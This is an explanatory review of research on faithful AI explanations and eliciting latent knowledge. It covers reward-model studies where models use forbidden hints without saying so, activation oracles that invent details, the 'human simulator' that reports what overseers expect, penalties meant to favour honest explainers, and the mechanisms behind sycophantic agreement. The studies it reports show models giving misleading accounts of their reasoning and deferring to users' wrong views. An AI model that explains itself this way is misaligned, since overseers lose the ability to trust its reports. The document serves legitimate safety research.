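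The same experiments also produced explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, at rates of about 6% to 15% depending on the model. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Readers would find an impartial principle respectable, so the explanation seems to err towards what they expect.

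The pattern across the datasets fits less well with the idea that models have generally learned to cover up influences that readers disapprove of. If they had, their explanations should mislead most when race, sex or age changes. In the income data, changing those features made no difference to the rate of misleading explanations, while changing education or occupation raised it. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures occur because complicated judgments are hard to put into words. The moral dilemmas did have the lowest average NSG, 6% compared with 43% for diabetes, but the datasets differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence of covering up.

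### Before and after training on approval

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model* instead of a human judge. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response as input and gives the response a score. It is an overseer in the sense used here, and its only input is the text. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) sets up situations where this limit should matter, using prompts that contain a hint leading to an answer the reward model scores highly, along with an instruction not to use the hint. A response can then score well if the language model uses the hint without mentioning it.

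The mathematics test gave the model an algebra problem and a "math book" containing the solution, with an instruction not to use the book's solutions. The other test asked it to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The sentence mentioned someone's occupation, such as toolmaker, and the instruction was not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. The main model in both tests was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It broke the rules even before any further training. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher when the book contained the solution, but the share of explanations that reported using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

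Ferreira and colleagues then had the model write ten responses to each training prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the best response over the worst. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the hint and the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer with the hint but not without it. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations when the model gave its most probable response and when they took the majority answer from 16 responses.

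| Training | Mathematics, single | Mathematics, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller, disclaimer if the answer changes | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Smaller, disclaimer only if the hint also fits | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
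| Larger, disclaimer if the answer changes | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Larger, disclaimer only if the hint also fits | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary preference training, without the disclaimers, raised the rate in six of eight comparisons. The biggest rise, from 14.1% to 25.0%, was in the pronoun test with the larger reward model. The rate in that test fell with the smaller reward model.

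This is the most direct evidence here for the claim that approval makes explanations worse, but it doesn't rule out another cause. The reward model scored the answer and the explanation together, and it gives higher scores to correct answers in the mathematics test. Training may therefore have taught the model to use the book more often while remaining just as unlikely to mention it. The number of unfaithful explanations would then rise even if the model had learned nothing new about how to explain itself.

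A simpler experiment suggests that the reward model affects the explanations a little. Ferreira and colleagues skipped the training and had the larger reward model pick the best of 16 responses. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. In the pronoun test, admissions rose from 23.3% to 30.3%, but stereotyped answers rose by more than twice as many percentage points.

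Ferreira and colleagues propose the disclaimers in the table as a remedy. Before the reward model scores a response, they run the prompt again without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint probably influenced it, and they add a sentence to the response admitting that it used the hint. In a stricter version, they add the sentence only if the original answer was the one the hint pointed to. This gives the reward model information about what caused the answer that it could not have inferred from the text. The disclaimers lowered the rate of unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary preference training. They worked much better for pronouns than for mathematics, where the looser version slightly raised the rate with the larger reward model.

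The remedy doesn't specifically reward explanations that admit the hint. It adds the disclaimer whether or not the explanation admits the hint, so the reward model can penalize both kinds of response for breaking the rule. The model may mainly learn to stop using the hint, which would also lower the count. But rates of admission typically rose, so this probably doesn't fully explain any drop. To apply the remedy, developers must also know which hint to remove and be able to write a sensible prompt without it. That is easy with a planted solution, but much harder when nobody suspects that a detail such as the postcode affects the answer.

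*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) avoids the problem of answers and explanations changing together by comparing pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, only one of which was faithful about a cue in the prompt. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, preferred the unfaithful response 63% of the time for a Gemini model and 71% for a Qwen model. Some prompts told the model not to let the cue sway it, so a faithful response admitted disobedience, but the preference was also strong for two cues without any such instruction. These percentages measure what a grader would reward, and a training run would be needed to show how much a model's explanations would change in response. Choosing the shorter response also favored the unfaithful one, between 69% and 82% of the time, so a developer who penalizes length could make explanations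 less faithful even if nobody found the shorter ones more convincing.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) found a change in the opposite direction when they computed the NSG of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released saved versions from each stage of training. The scores rose over the later stages, which include DPO on preference data, for both model sizes and for versions with and without extended reasoning. The largest reasoning model ended at 34.3%. This is evidence against the idea that any training on preferences must make explanations less informative. It doesn't contradict Ferreira and colleagues, because preference training was only one of several stages, the design didn't isolate the effect of approval of explanations, and the questions gave the model no forbidden hint to conceal. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*,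 trained models to explain themselves, but they rewarded disclosure of factors that affect the model's decisions, so their experiment doesn't test approval either.

None of these studies trained an explainer only on how convincing its explanations were and then compared its errors with outsiders' guesses. That experiment is the most important missing test of the claim about approval, and the bank could run it on its loan network.

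### Asking a second model about the activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that developers train to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, which makes it a working version of the explainer in the SmartVault story. In Anthropic's description, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the main model. The researchers record activations while the main model processes some text, then write the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question. In an early layer, they add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. The oracle then writes an answer as any language model would.

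The oracle learns this from three kinds of example. In some, the main model has been told to behave in a certain way, perhaps like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the main model's tendencies. In others, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the rest, it reproduces the text that came just before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activation.

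No overseer grades these answers for how convincing they sound. But the training has a weakness like the one in the bank's vetted data. Someone who had read the main model's text, including its instructions, could answer all three kinds of question without knowing anything else about the network. An oracle could therefore do well in training by recovering the text from the activations and reasoning from that. Whether it also learns to report how the main model interpreted the text depends on how the training generalizes.

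Some early results were encouraging. Anthropic tested oracles on four auditing tasks, in which researchers had trained a secret or a bad tendency into a model and the oracle had to find it. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four. In one task, the main model had learned to give clues to a secret word without stating it. The researchers took its activations at the start of its reply and asked the oracle for the word. They had trained the oracle on activations from before the main model learned its secret, so the oracle couldn't have picked up the word from its own training. The oracle's answers therefore seem to reflect real information from inside the network, though about what the main model had learned rather than why it gave an output.

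Anthropic also warns that an oracle may report its own inferences as the main model's. For example, a main model might register several clues that a user is Irish without ever drawing that conclusion. The oracle could infer it from the clues and report that the main model thinks the user is Irish. In the worst case, Anthropic says, oracles might make up specific claims that sound plausible.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found that something like this does happen. It tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models, on questions unlike those they had trained on. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently gave made-up details.

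Many apparent successes also had less interesting explanations. Sometimes the oracle recovered the words near the recorded activation and paraphrased them, which the researchers call *text inversion*. If a model has just written that it is unsure about a calculation, an oracle that reports this uncertainty may only have recovered the sentence. In other cases, the oracle relied on its own knowledge. The researchers asked about topics that Chinese models avoid for political reasons, hoping to uncover what the main model was withholding, but the oracle's answers came mostly from what it had learned about those topics in its own pretraining.

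The researchers therefore devised three tasks in which recovering the nearby text wouldn't help:

- The main model receives an arithmetic problem, and the oracle must give the answer from activations recorded before the main model has written any of it. The oracle produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- The main model has changed its answer to suit a user's preference, and its written reasoning justifies the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this from reasoning that the user hadn't influenced.
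- The main model works on a logic puzzle with a crucial piece of information missing. The oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about.

The oracle performed at or near chance on all three tasks. The second matters most for explanations, since the oracle has to identify what produced an answer when the text gives a false account. The oracle did better when the researchers asked why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought. But when they edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, its correct answers mostly restated keywords from nearby text. The oracles showed some ability in narrower settings closer to their training, such as choosing among several plausible reasons for a change of mind. They could also detect when researchers had slightly altered the main model's activations, before the effect showed in its writing.

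The paper proposes that evaluators also run an oracle without activations. If the oracle can answer correctly from the question alone, its correct answer is no evidence that it read anything from the main model. This run serves the same purpose as the observers who never saw the job applicant's file.

This check detects answers that come from the oracle's own knowledge, but it can't detect text inversion. An oracle that paraphrases the text needs the activations to recover it, so its performance will drop when the researchers remove them, just as it would if the oracle had been reading something deeper. The paper therefore also calls for tasks that control for the text. One such test, *activation sensitivity* in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), takes activations over the same words in different earlier contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. The improved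 oracles in that study did significantly better on it, so the failures of the released ones may be partly due to poor training. An answer that changes with the context could still be wrong. Similar checks would suit other methods that put activations into words, such as natural language autoencoders, which learn to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activations.

Text inversion resembles what the human simulator does, because the oracle uses the activations only to recover and paraphrase nearby words that a reader of the text already had.

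That doesn't make the oracle a human simulator. It may reason from the text using its own knowledge, without any model of what an overseer would conclude, and nobody trained it to match an overseer's opinion. Some of its failures don't look like attempts to say what people expect, since an overseer who can do arithmetic would not expect the same few numbers for every problem. Performance at chance could also mean that the recorded activations didn't contain the answer, for example because the main model hadn't finished the sum, in which case a perfect translator would have failed too. Stronger evidence that the oracle is a human simulator would be a case where another method can read the true answer from the activations, but the oracle instead gives the answer its overseer would have guessed.

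## Can a penalty on complexity or computing time favour the faithful explainer?

When a bank trains its explainer only on vetted cases, the faithful explainer and the human simulator give the same answers, so training can separate them only by using something other than the answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but their data contain no measurements of sunshine, so they can't make its score depend directly on whether the sun shone. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective however the circumstances change. They show that if a training method doesn't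 favour some robustly capable systems over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluators, even when every evaluation during training was correct.

A regularizer can lead training to favour one of two explainers that give identical answers. The theorem leaves open whether that would be the faithful one. Christiano and colleagues look for a regularizer that favours the faithful explainer, starting with penalties on complexity and the time taken to answer.

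### A dictionary or a model of a person

A human simulator answers as a person would, so it has to contain the person's whole picture of the world, including how the concepts in it relate to one another and how people reason from what they see. A direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary that matches each human concept to the main model's representation of it. It doesn't need to represent how robbers behave, because the main model already accounts for that. The translator should therefore be simpler, and a penalty on complexity should favor it. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the squares of the explainer's weights.

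Developers could widen the gap by training a separate explainer for each narrow topic, such as where the diamonds are. A translator for that topic needs only a few dictionary entries, while a human simulator may still need most of its model of a person to answer well. Even one trustworthy narrow explainer might help, because developers could then train a general explainer that has to agree with it.

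Unfortunately, the dictionary can grow with the main model, while the model of a person stays the same size. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a human simulator takes $10^6$ units to describe and that a direct translator takes 0.01 units for each node in the main model's Bayes net. With $n$ nodes, the penalties are

$$R_S = 10^6, \qquad R_F = 0.01\,n,$$

which are equal at $n = 10^8$. The table also includes a narrow translator that takes only 0.0001 units per node.

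| Nodes in the main model | Direct translator | Narrow translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ | $10^6$ |
| $10^8$ | $10^6$ | $10^4$ | $10^6$ |
| $10^{10}$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |

Above $10^8$ nodes, the penalty favours the human simulator over the general translator, and giving the penalty more weight makes this worse. Narrowing the topic raises the threshold to $10^{10}$ nodes but doesn't remove it. The bank would get no warning when it passed the threshold, because both explainers would still answer every vetted case correctly.

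Adding nodes to the main model doesn't necessarily lengthen the dictionary. The translator in the SmartVault story looks for the diamond at every point in space, and the same short instruction works for a thousand points or a billion. The dictionary grows when each human concept corresponds to a more intricate pattern in the main model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change according to three fixed rules. They imagine people who see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The main model tracks the individual cells. To report whether an object is present, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so a pattern with twice as many cells needs an entry twice as long. The people's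 rules about how objects behave grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the translator can be a longer program than a simulation of the people.

In a more familiar version, the main model represents the world in terms of fundamental physics, and the explainer has to report how many people are in a room. Each layer between the two, from fields to atoms to molecules to solid bodies, could make the translation longer. Christiano and colleagues admit that this isn't very realistic and that the translation can't keep getting longer forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing neural networks.

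Nobody has measured where the crossing point lies for a real network. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method which works on Bayes nets with up to $10^9$ parameters might work on a messy real system with up to $10^{12}$, because most of the real system's parameters wouldn't belong to one unified model of the world. On that view, a complexity penalty could work at first and then fail as main models grow.

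### Looking up an answer or working it out

A penalty on computing time gives the direct translator a different advantage. A human simulator has to reason through a person's picture of the world to answer even a simple question. The main model has already done its own reasoning to predict the footage, so a direct translator may only have to look up the result. Developers would penalise the time the explainer spends on each answer, which works only if training can change that time. An ordinary network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so developers need an explainer that can stop early on some questions.

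A large main model does not necessarily defeat a penalty on computing time. If the model has $10^{13}$ nodes and the translator must look at many of them for each question, the total time could be long even if each look is quick. The penalty could then favour a human simulator that always took the same time. But the simulator in the ELK report tries its best to work out what happened, which can take far longer on hard questions.

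For example, suppose somebody stages a theft by setting 20 hidden switches, and the footage gives only indirect evidence of their settings. An explainer that reasons from the footage by trying every combination has to consider $2^{20}$, or about a million. With 40 switches, it has to consider about a trillion. If the main model has already worked out the settings, a translator only has to read 20 or 40 values. The person who staged the theft knows the settings and can label the case correctly.

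The counterexample is a training set with no such questions. If a person could work out the answers fairly easily, the simulator needs only a modest, fixed amount of time, and a large enough main model again makes translation slower than simulation. The real world does contain problems far too hard for exact reasoning, such as deducing a message from its encrypted text, but the simulator may not need to solve any of them to get a perfect training score. The main model might not be able to decrypt the message either, in which case the translator has nothing to look up and neither explainer can answer.

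So the useful training questions are ones that the main model has solved and that would take a long time to work out from what the overseer sees, but whose answers the overseer knows for certain. Even then, the simulator might have another shortcut that saves more time than translating would.

Christiano and colleagues still think this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the one against the complexity penalty. Developers can do little to shorten the dictionary, but they can choose harder training questions, and nobody has ruled out that a clever enough set would make translation the fastest way to answer. Consistency checks across many inputs might also increase the simulator's computation.

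Christiano and colleagues would also count it as real progress if the explainer with the lowest loss were only partly honest, containing a direct translator as one of several tools but sometimes using the others to give bad answers. If developers knew what the other tools were, they could search for the translator that works best alongside them, then keep the translator and discard the rest. Developers usually won't know, and Christiano and colleagues have only a rough plan for that case. They thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that an improved time penalty would achieve even this partial result when combined with consistency checks and a penalty on which activations the explainer reads.

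### Can honest answers pay for themselves?

The comparison so far assumes that the human simulator needs its own model of a person. If it can reuse the one in the main model, and this reduces its penalty from $10^6$ units to 1,000, the penalty favours the simulator over the translator above $10^5$ nodes instead of above $10^8$.

In *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly*, Christiano had proposed a way to remove this advantage. In his example, the world model takes a trillion bits, written here as $N$. The intended head adds 10,000 bits and the instrumental head adds 1,000. He noticed that the intended head's extra bits are partly useful, because somebody who knows what words mean already knows a lot about how people will use them. A description of word meanings should therefore shorten the description of people.

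To exploit this, the network gets both heads, and its weights are filled in over two stages. In the first stage, training chooses the two heads and about half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. In the second, it chooses the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. Most possible descriptions of people would fail this condition, because the imaginary people wouldn't use words in their ordinary senses. If only one description in $2^{10{,}000}$ passes, the condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is

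$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000,$$

the same as for a network with only the instrumental head. The honest head has paid for itself, but Christiano didn't think this step could make training prefer it.

The next step is meant to supply the preference by labeling data in two ways. In the simple process, a person who is present answers questions about what is happening. In the complex process, people also consult camera footage, other witnesses, computer records and AI assistants before answering. The heads have to agree on a small dataset, where the simple process gets everything right. But the head that will answer users' questions must also fit a larger dataset, which includes some cases where the complex process revealed a mistake in the simple one.

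This rules out a main head that predicts the simple labels. One that predicts the complex labels would still fit, so Christiano needs it to cost more. He supposes that it takes 2,000 bits, partly because a network can't easily simulate AI assistants as large as itself. The possible pairs of heads then compare as follows:

| Main head | Other head | Bits in addition to $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Predicts simple labels | 1,000 |
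| Intended | Predicts complex labels | 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | 10,000 |
| Predicts complex labels | Predicts complex labels | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex labels | Intended | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex labels | Predicts simple labels | At least 2,000 |
| Predicts simple labels | Any | Doesn't fit the larger dataset |

The pair that takes the fewest bits has an honest main head, and it takes 1,000 fewer than the next pair. The second-to-last row also assumes that the two kinds of labels would agree fairly often even if the description of people were wrong. Otherwise, the agreement condition would save bits for the pair in that row too.

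Christiano's remaining step is to make the labels good enough, partly by training only on comparisons where people are confident which answer is better. He also hoped that the model could explain how people had gone wrong, so that people would only have to recognize its explanation as possible. The model might instead learn to make up such explanations, and training wouldn't penalize this if they were plausible enough. Christiano argued that training wouldn't favor it either if the earlier steps had worked.

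### Cheaper ways to satisfy the condition

Evan Hubinger, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, examines the agreement step in *Answering Questions Honestly Instead of Predicting Human Answers* (2021). He first asks whether the step is necessary. A world model that includes people also includes a lot about language, so the honest head might be able to reuse that information and add little of its own. He finds this quite plausible, but reuse could fail if the world model describes people as collections of neurons, which would make meanings hard to extract. It could also fail if the world model describes how people reason, mistakes included. An honest head that copied this description would copy the mistakes and answer like the instrumental head.

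He then looks for networks that exploit the agreement condition without becoming honest. In his version, the second head can be replaced by a yes-or-no check that must return "yes". Since the first-stage weights define this check, they can impose almost any condition on the second-stage weights, and the condition adds only the bits needed to state it.

A network with an instrumental head could, for example, leave its whole world model to the second stage and require that model to be logically consistent. This rules out a huge number of world models and so saves a huge number of bits. An honest network could require both consistency and agreement between the heads. But if consistency already fixes part of how people use language, agreement saves fewer bits, no longer enough to offset those needed to specify the honest head. Hubinger suggests imposing the conditions in several rounds so that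 the honest head can also benefit from consistency, but he isn't sure this would be enough.

The network could impose a more damaging condition, that its world model predict one half of every training input from the other half. This might determine nearly everything about the world, including how people talk, so that agreement would save almost nothing. Hubinger calls this probably the most fatal problem for Christiano's version. He proposes checking the condition on all possible inputs, so that the network gets no information from the condition about which ones occur in reality. Developers would need a second network to search for inputs where the check fails. This could still fail if real documents carried a cryptographic signature that the first network could recognize. Withholding the dataset from the second network would prevent that, but might make the method impossible to carry out.

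Checking all possible inputs is also difficult because people can't answer every bizarre question correctly. The heads should have to agree only where a person ought to understand the situation, and a test for this may take many bits to describe. The test is also trivial to pass if the second-stage weights describe people who understand nothing, because then the heads never have to agree. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. Such people are simple to describe, so the condition no longer rules out enough descriptions to save the bits that the honest head needs. He considers the problem basically fatal to this version unless somebody can define a set of basic factual questions without referring to the model of a person. He doesn't think defining such a set would be especially hard.

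The second-stage weights could also describe people who avoid difficult situations. For example, a world model might contain people who never choose to live for a million years, so it doesn't have to compute how they would answer questions if they did. Christiano proposed holding the honest head fixed while training adjusts the instrumental head to agree with it, so that simplifying the world brings no advantage in training. Hubinger found a version of this that he could analyze mathematically. It improves the odds against such shortcuts by a factor of two, measured in bits, but it includes a sampling step that is probably impossible with neural networks.

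Dividing the weights into stages also creates a problem. If the penalty on a weight is its square, a change of 2 in one stage adds a penalty of 4, while a change of 1 in each stage adds a total of 2. Training would then spread everything across both stages instead of leaving the description of people to the second. A penalty proportional to a weight's size removes this incentive, and Hubinger thinks networks that can grow with a fixed penalty per added part might solve the problem.

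These patches don't yet combine into a working method. Checking only the training data exposes the proposal to the data-prediction trick, and checking everything exposes it to people who understand nothing. Even a version without either flaw would only stop the explainer from benefiting from reusing the main model's description of people. It wouldn't resolve the original counterexample to the complexity penalty, in which the explainer models people on its own.

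### How long is a translation of a reason?

All of this concerns questions about the world. Applying it to questions about the reasons for an output requires inference, and the two penalties seem to swap effects there.

An explainer that can rerun the bank's network could explain a refused loan by changing each entry on the form in turn and naming the one that turns the refusal into an approval. These instructions are short and don't get longer as the network grows, because the explainer never has to interpret the activations. A complexity penalty might therefore favour this explainer even for a huge network. The penalty would do this most reliably if the explainer had to cover many kinds of decision, since the same procedure works for all of them, while a human simulator needs to know what people believe about each. For loans alone, the simulator could be as simple as a rule that blames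 the debt ratio unless it is low. In the diamond case, by contrast, narrowing the topic helps the translator.

A penalty on computing time favours the simulator. If one run of the network takes a billion operations and the form has four entries, rerunning the network with each entry changed once takes four billion. The simulator's rule about debt might take a thousand. The explainer can't reuse the original run for this, because the network computed only its decision for this applicant, not what it would have decided with a different postcode. If entries matter only in combination, the number of runs grows quickly, because four entries that can each be changed or left alone give 16 combinations, and 20 entries give more than a million. The exception is a network that adds up separate contributions, where an explainer can find the reason by comparing a few numbers.

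Many reasons aren't entries on a form. A language model might give cautious advice because it has represented the user as inexperienced, although the user never mentioned their experience. To report that reason, the explainer needs a dictionary entry for "inexperienced" and has to establish that this representation affected the advice. The translation then seems at least as long as the one for the diamond, so the crossing point applies again.

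Relying on simplicity is also risky if the explainer has only the main model's behavior to go on. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a related result about people. It treats behavior as the product of a reward function (what a person wants) and a planner (how those wants become actions). Some of the simplest pairs that fit a person's behavior are degenerate, and for any pair that fits, another of similar complexity also fits but has the opposite wants. A man who keeps eating cake may like cake and act on it, or he may hate cake and consistently do the opposite of what he wants. An appendix explores how the results extend to complexity measures that include computing time.

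The parallel is imperfect, because a bank can rerun its network or look inside it. But suppose the bank lets the explainer do this, trains the explainer on vetted cases, and penalizes computing time. If the facts on the form are enough to get those cases right, training will favor an explainer that never reruns the network, because each rerun takes time and doesn't improve the score.

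## Does it help to restrict what the explainer can see or know?

Penalties on complexity and computing time target how much work an explainer does. Other proposals target the information it uses. In the SmartVault, a human simulator needs the footage and a model of the people watching it, while a direct translator needs the steps that led up to the footage. If developers penalized the use of the footage or of knowledge about people, or removed access to either, the simulator's performance should drop more than the translator's.

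### Reading from early in the computation

The SmartVault's predictor first computes what happens in the vault, then what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious if an explainer relies on the later, "downstream" variables, because a translator should be reading the diamond's location, which the predictor computes earlier. They propose letting the explainer choose which activations it reads and penalizing it for all the computation used to produce them.

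An explainer could avoid this penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the work, so the proposal also penalizes the explainer's own computation. The pseudocode combines the two penalties by giving the explainer only the inputs and the random numbers that the predictor used to choose one version of events. The explainer has to recompute anything else it wants, and later variables take longer to recompute.

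Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips on camera long after the robber has left. If the predictor works out that the diamond was stolen at step 4 and that the screen rips at step 9, a translator can report the theft at step 4, but a human simulator must wait until step 9 to know whether a person watching would notice anything.

In the counterexample, a more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it can conclude that no person will believe there was a theft, even before it has worked out whether there will be one. An explainer can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or the overseer will believe it is. When the main model is very large, each further step takes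 so much computation that even a small chance of stopping early justifies a long search for such arguments.

Training will select this shortcut if it ever saves time without producing a wrong answer. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 training cases, a fault freezes the camera's picture at step 2, and at step 6 it becomes clear that nobody is coming to steal anything. The translator answers "Yes" at step 6 and the shortcut answers "Yes" at step 2, which saves an average of 0.2 steps per question across the dataset. Both explainers are right every time. Later a robber freezes the picture at step 2 and takes the diamond at step 6, and the shortcut still answers "Yes" at step 2. The vault might also do the tampering itself, since the search for good plans will find whatever tampering gets a "Yes" from the explainer.

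This explainer uses a translator whenever it finds no shortcut, so it isn't a pure human simulator. Christiano and colleagues would count a partly honest explainer like this one as progress.

The penalty works less well for explanations of reasons, because the overseer's evidence comes at a different point in the computation. The people watching the SmartVault rely heavily on the footage at the end of the predictor's computation. A loan officer relies on the application form, which is the network's input, and on the refusal, which is already stated in the question "Why did you refuse this loan?" A human simulator that reads only the form therefore uses the earliest variables and incurs almost no penalty. The faithful explainer has to look at what the network did with the form, so it incurs a larger one. The bank could hide the form and show the explainer only activations from the middle of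 the network, but those activations may still carry most of the form's contents. The activation oracles, for example, recovered nearby text from activations without any other access to it.

### What real language models compute first

Something like the case of the careful robber happens in language models that defer to their users. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions to which the user adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The study kept only the questions that a model got right without the opinion and wrong with it.

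Chen and colleagues ran a language model on prompts with and without a user's opinion. They copied the activations at the last position of the prompt from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. If this restored the right answer, the activations they replaced must already have carried whatever led the model astray. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. To find out when the model retrieves an answer, they repeated the copying with a no-opinion prompt in which they had swapped the letters of two choices, and it had no effect until layer 17. So the user's opinion reached the last position about five layers before the answer did. Disabling a small set of the components that carried the opinion removed most of the model's agreement with the user and left accuracy on ordinary questions nearly unchanged.

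An explainer penalized for each layer it used could thus read what the user believes at a smaller penalty than what the model takes to be true. The robber case differs in that the user states the opinion, whereas the predictor would have to infer that nobody will notice the tampering. The timings also apply to one position in the text. Chen and colleagues describe retrieval as moving information from the position of the chosen answer to the last position. The model may therefore have identified the right answer earlier at another position, and an explainer that read the whole prompt might find it there.

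*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence for reading early. It studies the EleutherAI models that answer accurately after the name "Alice" and by an unreliable rule after "Bob". The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations of one layer, on easy questions after "Alice". The truth and the model's output coincide on those questions, so the training data can't determine which of them a probe learns to predict. The researchers then tested the probes on hard questions after "Bob", where the truth and the output differ.

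Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, and probes on late layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer whose probe keeps at least 95% of the best probe's advantage over chance on data like the training data. Their best method scored 0.75 on average, where 0 matches a probe trained to follow Bob and 1 matches a probe trained to follow the truth. It scored 0.49 for subtraction and 0.88 for multiplication. In these experiments, preferring early layers usually favored the truth over Bob's judgments. But Bob's rules were crude. One of them judged whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words like "not" and "never". Nothing in these models predicts what an overseer will believe, so the experiment has no counterpart to the careful robber.

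It is also possible that the model never works out the truth. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked a model's preference between the correct answer and the user's wrong one across layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the preference moved towards the user's answer at around layers 16 to 19, and the model never strongly preferred the correct answer. In that case, a translator may find no correct answer in the earlier layers to report. But a model's activations can encode knowledge that doesn't show up as a preference, as the probes on Bob's questions showed.

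When the question is why a model agreed with the user, the useful information can appear late in the model's reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted whether the model would give in to the user's suggestion with only 55% to 68% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy rose to 73% to 78% by the sentence in which the model committed itself. The deference built up as the model wrote, so an explainer that avoided activations from late in the reasoning would miss much of what it should report.

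Reading activations from too early a layer can also turn up information that had no influence. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that three kinds of sycophancy were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, yet removing that information there had little effect on the output. The same intervention was about 80 times as disruptive several layers later. Information can therefore be present in the activations well before the model uses it. That is no problem for someone who wants to know where the diamond is. But an early layer of the loan network might clearly represent the missed payment even if no later layer uses it, and an explainer that gave the missed payment as the reason would then be wrong.

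### Limiting how many activations the explainer reads

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, several entrants wanted to penalize an explainer for the number of activations it reads. Others wanted to train a second network, a reconstructor, to rebuild the footage from the same activations the explainer reads, and to penalize the explainer whenever the reconstructor succeeded.

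Both versions fail in the careful robber case if the explainer can choose new activations for every question. A few activations may show that the robber controls the camera, while it takes many more to establish whether the robber goes on to steal. The reconstructor doesn't help much, because knowing that someone has secured the camera may be enough to predict what the overseer will conclude, even though it reveals little about the details of the footage.

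Developers could instead choose in advance a small set of activations that the explainer can read for each question. That would work if the main model stored each fact in a predictable place, as a Game of Life simulation does when it stores each grid cell separately. But the main model might keep a list of statements in some internal language and add to it as it detects new facts. The diamond's location could be the seventh item in one case and the three-hundredth in another. The explainer would have to search this list, so developers would have to let it choose what to read, and the careful robber would be a problem again.

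Developers could also give each of many explainers a different random selection of activations, hoping that some selections allow translation but not simulation. Whether this works depends on which of the two needs more activations. In the made-up figures below, translation and simulation each need every activation in their own set, the two sets don't overlap, and developers keep each activation independently with the same probability.

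| Translator needs | Simulator needs | Chance of keeping each activation | Selections that allow translation | Selections that allow translation but not simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 37% | 0.4% |

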